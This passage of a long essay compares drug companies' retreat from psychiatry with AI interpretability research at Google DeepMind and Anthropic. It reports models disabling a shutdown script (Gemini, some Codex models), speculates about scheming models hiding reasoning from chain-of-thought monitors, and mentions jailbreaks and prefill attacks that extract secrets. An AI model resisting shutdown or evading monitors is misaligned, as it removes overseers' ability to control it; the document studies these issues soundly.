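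Next, a company needs a target, meaning a molecule in the body for the drug to act on. Psychiatry's targets came from lucky finds. In 1950 the French surgeon Henri Laborit tried a new antihistamine, chlorpromazine, as a sedative before operations. At his suggestion, two psychiatrists gave it to agitated patients, and it reduced their hallucinations and delusions. Chemists then altered the molecule and got imipramine, which did nothing for psychosis but lifted people's mood. Later drugs are safer but mostly act on the same brain chemistry, and Hyman notes that even the newest antidepressants of 2013 were no more effective than imipramine. A working drug also did not reveal the cause of the illness. Hyman gives the example of morphine, which relieves pain even though a shortage of morphine does not cause pain.

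Companies then screened new compounds on animals. In the forced swim test, a researcher puts a rat in a beaker of cold water and times how long it swims before it gives up and floats. Imipramine makes rats swim for longer, so pharmacologists treated any other compound that did the same as a possible antidepressant. The test was always a doubtful model of human depression, since a single dose works on rats while patients usually need several weeks of treatment. It did find drugs that regulators approved, and for decades it seemed to work. But it selected for compounds that acted like imipramine, and Hyman suspects that it screened out effective drugs that worked in other ways. Nobody had validated this proxy against the real goal of better treatment for people.

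A biomarker, a measurable biological sign of a disease or of its response to treatment, could have caught the screen's mistakes early in human testing, but psychiatry had almost none. Trials relied on questionnaires and rating scales, and patients on a placebo often improved enough to hide any effect of the drug. In *Psychopharmacology in Crisis as Research Funds for New Psychiatric Drugs Diminish*, Cressy reports the clinical pharmacologist Adam Cohen's complaint that researchers had paid too little attention to how to measure depression and psychosis.

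A company therefore learned whether it had a drug only from the large final trials known as phase III. Science News' *No New Meds* reports that a molecule similar to Eli Lilly's schizophrenia drug LY2140023 had worked in mice, and that the drug itself seemed to reduce psychosis in small pilot studies. In March 2011 Lilly began enrolling 1,100 people in a phase III trial. A year and a half later it dropped the drug because early results showed that patients taking it were doing no better than those on a placebo. AstraZeneca had a similar failure with the antidepressant TC-5214, which it had kept developing after it stopped looking for new depression drugs. It wrote off $146.5 million, Dawn reported.

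Companies also learned very little from these failures. A drug may fail because it doesn't affect its target enough, or because the target has nothing to do with the illness. Becker, Seeman and colleagues (2015), in *What can triumphs and tribulations from Alzheimer’s disease drug research tell us*, argue that Alzheimer's trials could not distinguish between these two explanations, and researchers understood the biology of Alzheimer's better than that of any major psychiatric disorder. After a failure like Lilly's, a company could not be sure whether to try a better drug on the same target or to abandon the target.

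Researchers at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which gets part of its funding from drug companies, compared brain drugs with others in Scientific American's *A Dearth of New Meds*:

| | Brain drugs | All drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering human trials that reach the market | 8.2% | 15% |
| Drugs that succeed in phase III | 46% | 66% |
| Years in human testing | 8.1 | about 6 |
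| Years awaiting approval | 1.9 | 1.2 |

At these rates a company has to put about 2.2 brain drugs through phase III to get one success, against 1.5 for drugs in general, so it pays for over 40% more phase III trials, which are the most expensive kind. Phase III also accounts for more than half of the overall gap in success rates. If brain drugs had matched the average in phase III and done as badly as they did in the other stages, almost 12% would have reached the market. The figures cover all brain drugs, so Alzheimer's failures probably make psychiatric drugs look somewhat less successful than they were.

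Companies had other worries too, but their own scientists describe the scientific problems in much the same way. In *Neuropsychopharmacology renaissance in Japan*, Ozaki, Kimura and colleagues (2023), three of whom work for drug companies, attribute the cuts of around 2010 to diagnosis by symptoms and the difficulty of finding drug targets.

### Generics, payers and cancer

Weak demand is a poor explanation for the retreat. One American adult in five was taking a psychiatric drug in the early 2010s, and several classes of these drugs had been among the industry's most profitable products. But even when many people want treatment, a health system may be unwilling to pay for a new drug if old ones cost very little.

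As patents on Prozac and its rivals expired, cheap generic copies took over the market. *Pharma Takes Hit As 'Blues' Drugs Fade to Black* (The Fiscal Times, 2012) reported that worldwide antidepressant sales peaked at $15 billion in 2003 and that analysts expected them to drop below $6 billion by 2016. An industry observer in BioSpectrum Asia's *Is big pharma backtracking from neurosciences?* attributes drug companies' departures from psychiatry largely to generics.

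The psychiatrist Guy Goodwin has given both explanations. In March 2011 companies, regulators, patients' groups and academics met privately to discuss the retreat. Nutt and Goodwin (2011) wrote up the conclusions in *ECNP Summit on the future of CNS drug research in Europe 2011*. They found it hard to avoid the view that companies were pessimistic about the commercial promise of the science, and they treated payers, regulators and lawsuits as secondary reasons. They also suspected that managers with business degrees had replaced scientists at the top of many companies. Later, in a newspaper article that the University of Oxford reproduced, Goodwin said the main reason was that health services did not want to pay for new drugs while cheap ones were available.

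The two explanations are hard to separate, because generics mostly block new drugs that are not clearly better. Imipramine was already decades old when Prozac arrived, but Prozac sold extremely well because it was much safer in an overdose, which could kill a patient taking imipramine. By 2010 companies had few such improvements left to sell. Becker and colleagues cite two large trials, one of antipsychotics and one of antidepressants, that found newer drugs no more effective than older ones. Payers therefore had good reason to refuse a higher price. To persuade them, a company needed a more effective drug or a way to identify the patients for whom an existing drug worked better, and both required better measures.

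Other fields help to separate the two causes. It is easy to measure whether an antibiotic works, since it either kills the bacteria or doesn't, usually within days. Yet according to Nutt and Goodwin, companies abandoned antibiotics too in the 1990s, after regulators recommended that new ones be more effective than the existing ones, which proved impossible. So a good measure is not enough to keep companies in a field where they can't sell what they find. Alzheimer's disease is closer to the opposite case. No cheap generic slowed the disease, and analysts expected any drug that did so to be an instant blockbuster, but Pfizer and Amgen still left. Amgen's head of research said in BioPharma Dive's *Big pharma backed away from brain drugs. Is a return in sight?* that the industry's understanding of neurological disease was rudimentary, that development took too long and that the company saw clearer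 opportunities elsewhere. Several competitors stayed, so the poor science did not drive everyone out, but generics can't explain why these two companies left.

Nutt and Goodwin compared depression with epilepsy. Over about a decade, companies registered ten new drugs for epilepsy and only one for major depression. They saw no reason to think the science behind the epilepsy drugs was better. They attributed the difference to regulators, who accept trials that add a new drug to a patient's existing treatment for epilepsy but discourage such trials for depression. They may be right about the rules. But doctors can also count seizures and have no comparable measure for depression, which would explain the difference at least as well.

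Drug companies' interest in cancer research seems at first to be evidence against that explanation. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) used data from 2014 to 2023 to calculate the chance that a drug entering human trials would reach the market. It was 8.8% in psychiatry, 6.7% across all diseases and 4.7% in cancer. If companies simply went where drugs were most likely to succeed, they would have left cancer for psychiatry. But the retreat from psychiatry may itself explain some of the difference, because the companies that stayed may have kept only their safest projects, while cancer research filled up with near-identical drugs competing for the same patients.

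But companies can bear a low success rate if failures come early, as in the last section's worked example. Chancellor reports that drug companies increasingly look for surrogate signs of efficacy in the first phase of human trials. The share of drugs passing that phase fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies were stopping weak drugs before they became expensive. Cancer researchers can often see within months whether a tumour is shrinking, an early measure that psychiatry lacked. The study of blood cancers by Budish and his colleagues suggests that private investors respond to such measures. Successful cancer drugs also fetch very high prices, which psychiatric drugs did not. Nutt and Goodwin complained that health systems paid for expensive cancer drugs that did not always work very well while refusing new psychiatric ones.

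Drug companies probably stopped looking for new kinds of psychiatric drug mainly because they had no way to measure progress, while competition from generics was the main reason they stopped developing variations on old ones. Those variations had hidden the lack of progress, and as Hyman observes, the steady flow of approvals made the stall in the science look sudden.

The remedies proposed in 2011 and 2013 also fall on both sides. Nutt and Goodwin wanted longer patents for brain drugs, which would have raised the companies' share of the value. They also wanted shared research to standardize how companies test medicines. Hyman put more weight on public and charitable money for basic research into the causes of mental illness. He thought psychiatry knew too little to copy the Alzheimer's biomarker consortium, because researchers who don't know what a disease is can't tell which signs of it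 to measure. But Goodwin told Cressy that charities gave almost nothing to mental-health research.

### Karuna and the partial return

In late 2023, Bristol Myers Squibb, which had largely left psychiatric research, agreed to pay $14 billion for Karuna Therapeutics, a small Boston company with a new schizophrenia drug. AbbVie offered about $9 billion for Cerevel Therapeutics, whose similar drug failed two mid-stage trials in 2024.

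BioPharma Dive recounted the history of Karuna's drug in 2024. In the 1990s Lilly tested a molecule called xanomeline on nearly 350 people with Alzheimer's, hoping to improve their thinking. The effect on thinking was modest, but the researchers noticed that patients became less psychotic. A small schizophrenia study found the same benefit. Older antipsychotics block dopamine, whereas xanomeline acts on different receptors. It also acts on those receptors in the gut, which made people ill, so Lilly stopped developing it. In 2012 Karuna licensed it for $100,000 and combined it with a second drug that blocks its effects outside the brain. About a hundred investors declined to invest in the company. The combination, known as KarXT, then succeeded in three trials, and US regulators approved it for schizophrenia in September 2024 under the name Cobenfy.

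None of this depended on the advances that Hyman had hoped for. Lilly found the effect by accident, as Laborit had with chlorpromazine, and Karuna's contribution was a clever way round the side effects. The trials measured success by the severity of symptoms, and a useful drug did well even on that crude scale. Richard Hargreaves, who led Bristol Myers's main neuroscience research centre, told BioPharma Dive that failure rates were still very high and that he did not expect the company to change its strategy of watching small firms without committing large resources of its own.

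In April 2025 the drug failed to improve symptoms significantly when patients took it alongside another antipsychotic, according to BioSpace's *BMS positions Cobenfy as safer alternative ahead of pivotal Alzheimer’s psychosis readout* (2026). One investment firm had predicted sales of $1 billion a year starting in 2026. Actual sales were $56 million in the first quarter and, according to Fierce Biotech's *Bristol Myers delays Cobenfy Alzheimer’s psychosis readout again amid another quarterly beat* (2026), $63 million in the second.

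Bristol Myers now hopes to sell the drug for psychosis in people with Alzheimer's. It has repeatedly postponed the main results, first after it found irregularities at some trial sites and later because patients were enrolling slowly. It also postponed them because patients in one trial were relapsing more slowly than expected. The slower relapses could mean that the drug works or that the comparison group is doing unusually well, and nobody will know which until the company unblinds the data in 2027.

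In November 2026 Bristol Myers Squibb released its first results from these trials. Over 12 weeks, patients' scores for hallucinations and delusions fell by an average of 12.0 points, or 83%, from a starting level of 14.4. But this stage of the trial had no placebo group, and all the patients knew they were taking the drug. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *CTAD 2026* (2026) acknowledged that they could not separate the drug's effect from ordinary fluctuation in symptoms or from the effect of taking part in a study, a difficulty researchers also had in 2010.

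The Karuna purchase seems to owe more to one promising drug than to better science. Drug companies' wider spending on neuroscience had already begun to recover. BioSpectrum Asia reports that their upfront payments to neuroscience partners rose from $400 million in 2010 to almost $4 billion in 2020, mostly for diseases such as Alzheimer's. Large companies had partly replaced their own laboratories with the option to buy what small firms discovered. Nutt and Goodwin had doubted that this could work, because venture capitalists rarely wait more than ten years. Karuna took twelve years to get from licence to approval, even though it started with a molecule that Lilly had already tested on people.

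### Where the parallel with AI holds

Alignment researchers, like psychiatrists, mostly diagnose from behaviour. If two models both give deceptive answers, one may be pursuing a hidden goal while the other has learned to say what people like to hear, and a treatment that works on one might fail on the other. The forced swim test also shows a risk of using proxy tasks. If researchers choose new alignment methods by how well they score on problems that existing methods already handle, they may keep producing variations on reinforcement learning from human feedback and think the field is advancing.

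The research itself is very different, because an AI company can record everything that happens inside its model, make a thousand copies and treat each one differently, which a psychiatrist can't do with a patient. The company can get results in hours or days, whereas a brain drug spends eight years in human trials. It can also deliberately build a model with a known disorder, which makes a far better test subject than a rat in cold water. Late, expensive failures were much of the reason drug companies left psychiatry, and AI companies can mostly avoid them when studying problems that already occur in today's models. But psychiatrists can study millions of patients with the actual illness, while alignment researchers have no example of the failure that worries them most.

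AI companies also can't leave alignment the way GlaxoSmithKline left psychiatry. A drug company that stops studying depression can still sell cancer drugs, but an AI company needs some alignment research for every model it sells. The analogy therefore gives little reason to expect AI companies to shut down alignment research, though exploratory work that customers never notice is more vulnerable to cuts.

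When progress can't be measured, the most important difference between drug companies and AI companies is regulation. A drug company has to prove that a drug works before selling it, so if it can't measure an improvement, it earns nothing from the drug. No regulator requires an AI company to prove that an alignment method works before it sells a model. The company can sell the model even if the method does nothing, so it has one less reason to abandon the research. But it also has much less reason to look for a better measure. Unlike a drug company with an accepted surrogate endpoint, it would not get its product to market any sooner by validating a measure of hidden goals.

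Bristol Myers could neglect psychiatry for years and still buy its way back in once a small firm had something to sell, though the delay harmed patients. An AI company that put off research on catastrophic failures could also buy someone else's results later, but only if those results came before the systems that needed them.

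## Google DeepMind's interpretability team changes its goals

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, kept its interpretability team when the team's main line of work disappointed, whereas GlaxoSmithKline shut its psychiatric laboratories when it lost confidence in the research. The DeepMind researchers changed their goals instead. They had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool that many people hoped would make the inside of a model readable. The tool's scores on their quality measures improved, but it took the team until early 2025 to establish that this improvement meant little.

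### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 9B, the open Google model that the team used for the experiments below, the list has 3,584 entries. Most entries respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents far more concepts than the list has entries, so it spreads each concept over many entries and the concepts overlap.

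A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate them again. It converts the activations *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths, about 131,000 in one of the team's versions, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

x̂ = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, each *f* is the strength of that pattern for the current token, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the patterns, and the rule for computing the strengths, to make this total as small as possible:

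‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features that are not zero)

The squared term penalises a bad reconstruction. The λ term penalises using many features at once, and the researcher chooses λ to set the strength of that penalty. Nobody specifies which concepts the network should find. After training, people label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. They can also turn a feature up by hand. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a later release of such tools, illustrates this with a model that normally answers that it has no personal preferences. Turning up its pirate features produces the answer that it enjoys plundering.

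The method took off in October 2023, when Anthropic researchers extracted a large number of readable features from a very small language model, a result listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Other groups then competed to build better autoencoders, and they needed a way to say which was better. They mostly used two numbers. Sparsity is the average number of features active on a token, and lower is better because a person can read twenty labels but not two thousand. Reconstruction error is the gap between *x* and x̂. Researchers often express it through its effect on the model's predictions:

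loss recovered = (*L*ᵣₑₘₒᵥₑ − *L*ᵣₑᵦᵤᵢₗₜ) ÷ (*L*ᵣₑₘₒᵥₑ − *L*)

Here *L* is the model's prediction error when its activations are left unchanged. The other two terms are its error when researchers delete the activations and when they replace them with the autoencoder's reconstructions. If these errors were 2.0, 10.0 and 2.4 respectively, the autoencoder would recover 7.6 ÷ 8.0, or 95%, of the loss.

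An autoencoder can always reconstruct activations more accurately if it is allowed to use more features at once. So researchers compared designs at the same sparsity and counted a lower error as an advance. In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind called sparsity and loss recovered "cheap metrics".

### Why better scores settled so little

The two numbers measure how far an autoencoder is from perfect reconstruction with a handful of readable features. Reaching that point would have been a major success, but nobody expected to, and nobody had validated the numbers as measures of progress short of it. Nobody knew what an improvement from 93% to 95% would let a researcher do, or how low the error had to be before an autoencoder would reveal, for example, that a model was lying. Researchers also couldn't check the features against the concepts that a language model really uses, because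 nobody has a list of them.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial activations built from known features, which let researchers check how many of those features the autoencoders recovered. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations (an R² of 0.71) but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The method may work better on real activations, but the test shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input fairly well from the wrong features.

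A third score was supposed to check whether the features made sense. One language model writes a description of each feature from examples, then uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new text. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, eight Google DeepMind researchers, described an extreme case in which this score would be misleading. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, 3,584 unreadable ones would account for nearly all of the reconstruction of the activations, and each of the others would respond to one particular pair of adjacent words. The average score would be excellent because about 97% of the features would be perfectly readable, even though those features explained almost nothing. The researchers recommended giving more weight to features that are active more often.

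Neel Nanda, who leads the team, recalled in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that they spent the first half of 2024 improving "pretty mediocre metrics" without learning much. His account fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which effort shifts to tasks that can be measured, except that the researchers shifted their effort without needing a reward from an employer.

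### The negative results of March 2025

The team eventually tried a different kind of test, checking whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped with some task that people outside interpretability cared about. It reasoned that if SAEs were going to matter for ambitious goals later, they should already help with such a task. Smith and colleagues published the outcome as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*.

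The task was to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. The researchers made this harder by adding jailbreaks, or text that tricks a model into complying. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contained. They used 4,046 examples for training. Another 3,850 came from different collections and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data. These mattered most because a detector in real use has to handle tricks that its designers did not foresee.

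The competing method was a linear probe, about the simplest detector there is. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The researchers expected it to do well on familiar prompts but to learn accidental cues that would cause errors on unfamiliar ones. A detector restricted to a few autoencoder features should make fewer such mistakes, because it would have to rely on concepts like danger or violence.

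The opposite happened. The linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it matched the probe on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team wondered whether its autoencoders had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. Even a linear probe did worse on unfamiliar prompts when it used the rebuilt activations, so the autoencoder had failed to rebuild some of the information needed for detection.

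Autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. Among the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the researchers found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by relying on punctuation. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison, which was slightly unfair to autoencoders because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data.

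*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a parallel study of detectors under difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data, had similar results. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on a particular dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance. Simpler methods could also find accidental cues in data. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote the paper, so it was not a wholly independent check. Anthropic researchers reported that autoencoders had a small advantage in detecting biological misuse, which came from taking each feature's strongest response anywhere in the prompt. Across their own datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that this technique did not consistently beat ordinary detectors that could also use the whole prompt.

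Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argued that even an autoencoder that separated every concept perfectly might lose to a linear probe, because a detector built from a few concepts won't necessarily work better in new situations. He saw the experiment as evidence against the idea that such detectors generalize better, and to some extent against the usefulness of interpretability in general, more than as evidence against autoencoders. Nanda replied that a tool justified by its usefulness should be useful for tasks like detecting harmful intent, and that the size of the gap between the autoencoders and the probe suggested the autoencoders had missed the right concept.

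Marks has the stronger argument about this experiment. Smith and colleagues admitted that, in hindsight, they were much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have won. But they had not relied on it alone. Other groups had found poor results when they used autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things, and the few successes seemed contrived. The team thought that if autoencoders were a real breakthrough, it should not have been so hard to find a use for them.

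The decision was narrower than the post's title suggests. The team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment" but kept using them to explore problems that nobody yet understood. It also speculated that the field had invested too much in them. Both the decision and the speculation rested on comparing autoencoders with a simpler method, which researchers could skip when computing the usual scores.

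### A distant goal, a proxy task and two weeks

Later in 2025 Nanda also gave up on the field's most ambitious vision. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote that it was "probably dead" and that Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. On 1 December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the team's new policy. The team would no longer aim to reverse-engineer a network completely, and would instead work on specific problems that might stand in the way of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

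The team changed its goals partly because reverse-engineering had met persistent obstacles. Autoencoders still left a significant error. When researchers disabled one component of a network, others often compensated, which made the results hard to interpret. Models had also begun to work through problems in long written chains of thought and to use outside tools, while most interpretability methods examine the computation of one token at a time. The same advances gave researchers real problems to study instead of imagined ones, because models now sometimes cheated at tasks or recognised that they were being tested.

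Under the policy, a project normally begins with a "North Star", an important goal that nobody can test yet, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being evaluated. The researcher then picks a proxy task on a present-day model, for example suppressing this behaviour in a model that already shows it, as an Anthropic team had done. The DeepMind team considers a proxy good if success would make the researcher believe that the North Star was closer. Finding a goal that other people have hidden in a model meets this criterion, but lowering an autoencoder's reconstruction error does not, because the team could not name the goal it served.

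Next, the researcher tries the simplest methods: changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a linear probe, or adding a fixed pattern to the activations to steer the model. A new or complicated method is worth developing only if these fail. The team admitted that it and others have a strong bias towards intellectually satisfying techniques.

Curiosity-driven projects can start without a proxy task, but the team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is promising. By that deadline, the researcher should be able to test the new insight, even if only by predicting how some intervention will change the model's behaviour. A researcher who can't do this may extend the deadline once, but should otherwise try another approach or project.

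Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin followed roughly this path in a project that the team supervised. They compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model, and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to go over its work again. The base model could also backtrack reasonably well when they supplied the word "Wait", so they guessed that the extra training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack rather than how. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

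The policy gives researchers feedback but doesn't validate their proxies, as the team acknowledges. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for ways a proxy might fail to measure progress toward the goal, and change the proxy when it does fail.

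### Why a model resisted being shut down

The policy worked best in the team's investigation of shutdown resistance. In the scenario, a model solves a series of maths problems on a computer, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it learns that the computer will shut it down if it asks for the next problem. It has access to the shutdown script and can disable it. Some models disabled the script, in some cases even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

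This looks like an AI defending its own existence, which would be alarming. The team's long-term goal was to tell whether apparently misaligned behaviour has a harmless explanation. Its proxy task was to explain this case in Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models. Examining such a large model's internals would have taken a lot of resources, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought, in which the model seemed confused. It had been told both to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, could not do both, and sometimes prioritised the maths.

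The explanation came from the model's account of its reasoning, which could be wrong, so the researchers tested it. They changed the prompt to state that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else. If the model had been protecting itself, a clearer instruction should not have made much difference. Gemini complied every time, and the team ended the investigation without using any tools for examining the model's internals.

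This is good evidence that Gemini was confused, though it doesn't explain why the model put the maths first when the instructions conflicted. It also doesn't show whether other models were confused in the same way. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The Google researchers could not examine those models, but they speculated that a model trained heavily on programming might treat the shutdown script as another puzzle to solve.

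In a companion post published the same day, Google DeepMind described the case as a first attempt at an easier version of the real problem. A model that was scheming, or secretly working against its developers, might keep its reasons out of its chain of thought and behave well whenever the instructions were clear. Reading its chain of thought and varying its prompts would then provide much weaker evidence. The investigation shows that these simple methods can rule out scheming in a model that isn't doing it, but gives little evidence about whether they could detect a model that is.

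### Can breakthroughs be planned?

Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected in the comments on Google DeepMind's post that important discoveries rarely start from a plan for having an impact. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before devising them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. He also thought that much of AI safety research had given up on understanding intelligence and that pragmatic interpretability was another step in that direction, although he later clarified that he was mainly criticizing other work.

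Rohin Shah, who leads the wider safety team at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the kind of incremental work that Ngo was criticising. He listed several lines of research, including monitoring chains of thought, that might prevent a catastrophe, but added that people might not be able to know in advance that the problem was solved. This bothered Ngo. He had come to prefer scientific understanding partly because people can tell beforehand whether it has worked, and he thought that without it they would be relying on luck.

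Ngo worries that success on a proxy task shows only that a method worked on this year's models, and that without some theory of why it worked, there is little reason to trust it on a very different one. One commenter made a similar point about the prefill attack, in which a researcher writes the opening words of a model's confession and lets the model continue. The attack extracts secrets from current models, but a more capable model may detect the technique, so today's proxy tasks could favour methods that will soon stop working. However, ambitious reverse-engineering had not produced the theory that Ngo wanted. We also remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and the argument leaves out everyone who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing.

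The team had anticipated some of this in an appendix to the post. It accepted that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and reported that its own members disagreed about how much to prioritise it. It wrote that "ideally, some fraction of the field should take this approach", but did not say how large a fraction. It argued for moving people towards more directed work because researchers already enjoy curiosity-driven work and so probably do too much of it, though it found it hard to tell whether too many people were working on reverse-engineering in particular. It answered the charge of giving up by saying that, in a technical sense, it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AGI safe. David Bau, a computer scientist who had commented on a draft, published a response called *In Defense of Curiosity*.

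How many discoveries the team misses because of the policy depends mainly on the two-week check. Like the poor test in the earlier worked example, the check can do harm if every project that fails it is stopped, and nobody knows how many good ideas fail. The team softens the check by letting researchers try another approach to the same problem, and by allowing more time for work such as designing new kinds of network. Manso's theory also supports prompt feedback, as long as an early failure doesn't count against the person who tried.

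Still, a strict version would have ended some good projects. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic spent a month or two asking, without a definite aim, what a chatbot's "Assistant" character consists of. The group found a pattern in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and only then devised objective tests for it. Lindsey considers such tests useful at the end of a project but not much help before then. Google's researchers agreed that this approach suited his group, which has unusually good judgement and gets to study new models before almost anyone else, but they did not think most of their readers were in that position.

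Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thought the retreat had come too late. He thanked Nanda for changing course in public, since "most people pivot quietly", but called the outcome entirely foreseeable. He had deliberately left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems he helped write in 2021. He blamed interpretability researchers' admiration for Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who did more than anyone to establish the field.

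Hendrycks deserves credit for doubting the grand ambition early. It is less clear that anyone could have predicted the result for autoencoders, since the researchers who knew them best expected them to beat the linear probe. The team regrets not using proxy tasks from the start, which it believes would have made its progress in 2024 much faster. It decided to step back about 17 months after Anthropic's first striking result. Eli Lilly's final trial of its schizophrenia drug ran for roughly as long before the company gave up, but the Google team changed its mind after a test that needed only a few thousand prompts.

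### A change of goals without a visible cut

None of this means Google cut its spending on interpretability. Early in 2025, Google DeepMind was recruiting for its safety team and listed interpretability under one of the team's two main themes. Around the time of the negative results, it was also hiring for a new group within Nanda's team to apply interpretability to models in production. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised several roles across all the safety team's areas of work. Google does not publish a budget for the interpretability team, and a job notice for the wider group doesn't show interpretability's share of the money. But Google would probably not have been hiring if it were retreating as drug companies retreated from psychiatry.

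The team did not abandon autoencoders either. It released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of them for outside researchers, less than three weeks after announcing the pragmatic policy. Its goal clearly changed, though, from understanding a network completely to solving particular safety problems with whatever method works.

Commercial pressure could also explain a move towards practical work, though the team denies it. In its 2025 notice for the applied group, Google DeepMind stated that the group's leaders would choose projects for their effect on AGI safety "rather than e.g. commercial incentives". Employees have reason to say this, so their word is weak evidence. The commercial explanation is less likely, however, because people outside the large AI companies had argued for the same approach and the negative results came before the move. The team probably persisted with autoencoders through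 2024 because it lacked a validated measure, and it changed course because it had a better test and more interesting models to study.

The team's work in 2026 fits the policy. In one update, Google DeepMind asked which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-relevant traits. The researchers took a model that had only been pretrained to predict text and applied only supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example answers. To their surprise, most of the traits seemed to come from these two stages, and later reinforcement learning seemed to add little. They warned that this might not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

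The surprising finding suggested an easy fix, removing the bad examples from the fine-tuning data. In the next update, Google DeepMind reported that this often works surprisingly poorly and examined seven possible reasons, using traits such as negative emotion and confusion about the date. The team had evidence against the obvious fix within one update, whereas in 2024 it had spent six months improving a score without learning whether its tool was useful.

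The wider safety team has moved further towards practical use. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that it now focuses more on "landing things in production". Whether engineers adopt a method for a real model is a test of its practical usefulness, which reconstruction error does not measure. Adoption also makes the method easier to defend inside a company, if Arora, Belenzon and Sheer are right that firms invest more in science that their own inventions use.

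## Anthropic narrows its interpretability agenda while Goodfire widens its own

A year and two days after Google DeepMind announced its pragmatic policy, Anthropic's interpretability team explained a similar change. The change was larger for Anthropic, because its founders had built the company partly around the hope of explaining language models completely. A few weeks earlier, a researcher at Goodfire, a startup that Anthropic has invested in, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that whole networks may be much easier to understand than the field believed.

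### The original bet

Chris Olah began trying to reverse-engineer image networks at Google and continued at OpenAI. When he, Dario Amodei and others left to found Anthropic, they made this work central to the new company and turned it towards language models, as Amodei recalled in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. They planned to break a model into features that people can understand and trace how those features work together. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which together with "capital" triggers Austin. If researchers could trace every such step, they might find a model's tendency to deceive before it deceived anyone.

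Anthropic's team used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the team had found at most about 3% of them.

Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, like an MRI scan for models. He also set Anthropic a nearer goal, that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He saw the work as urgent because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them without knowing how they worked.

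The 2027 goal is better than a target for reconstruction error because it describes something that people outside the field want. It is still hard to score, because showing that a tool detects *most* problems requires knowing how many there are, and researchers know only about the ones they planted or discovered some other way. The goal also doesn't require a complete explanation of a model. A crude detector that caught most problems would meet it, even if a detailed map of the network that caught few did not. Amodei admitted there was still a gap between the theory and its practical value.

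Anthropic's original investment in interpretability was mainly for safety, but Amodei also expected the company to benefit commercially. He wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a unique commercial advantage from interpretability in industries where decisions must be explained. Lenders, for example, often can't use AI to assess mortgages because the law requires them to explain their decisions. He told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves.

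### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Lindsey (2026) described the team's new priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December. The team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by decomposing them. Over the past year it had moved substantially towards research that it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying what Lindsey calls model cognition, at several levels of abstraction.

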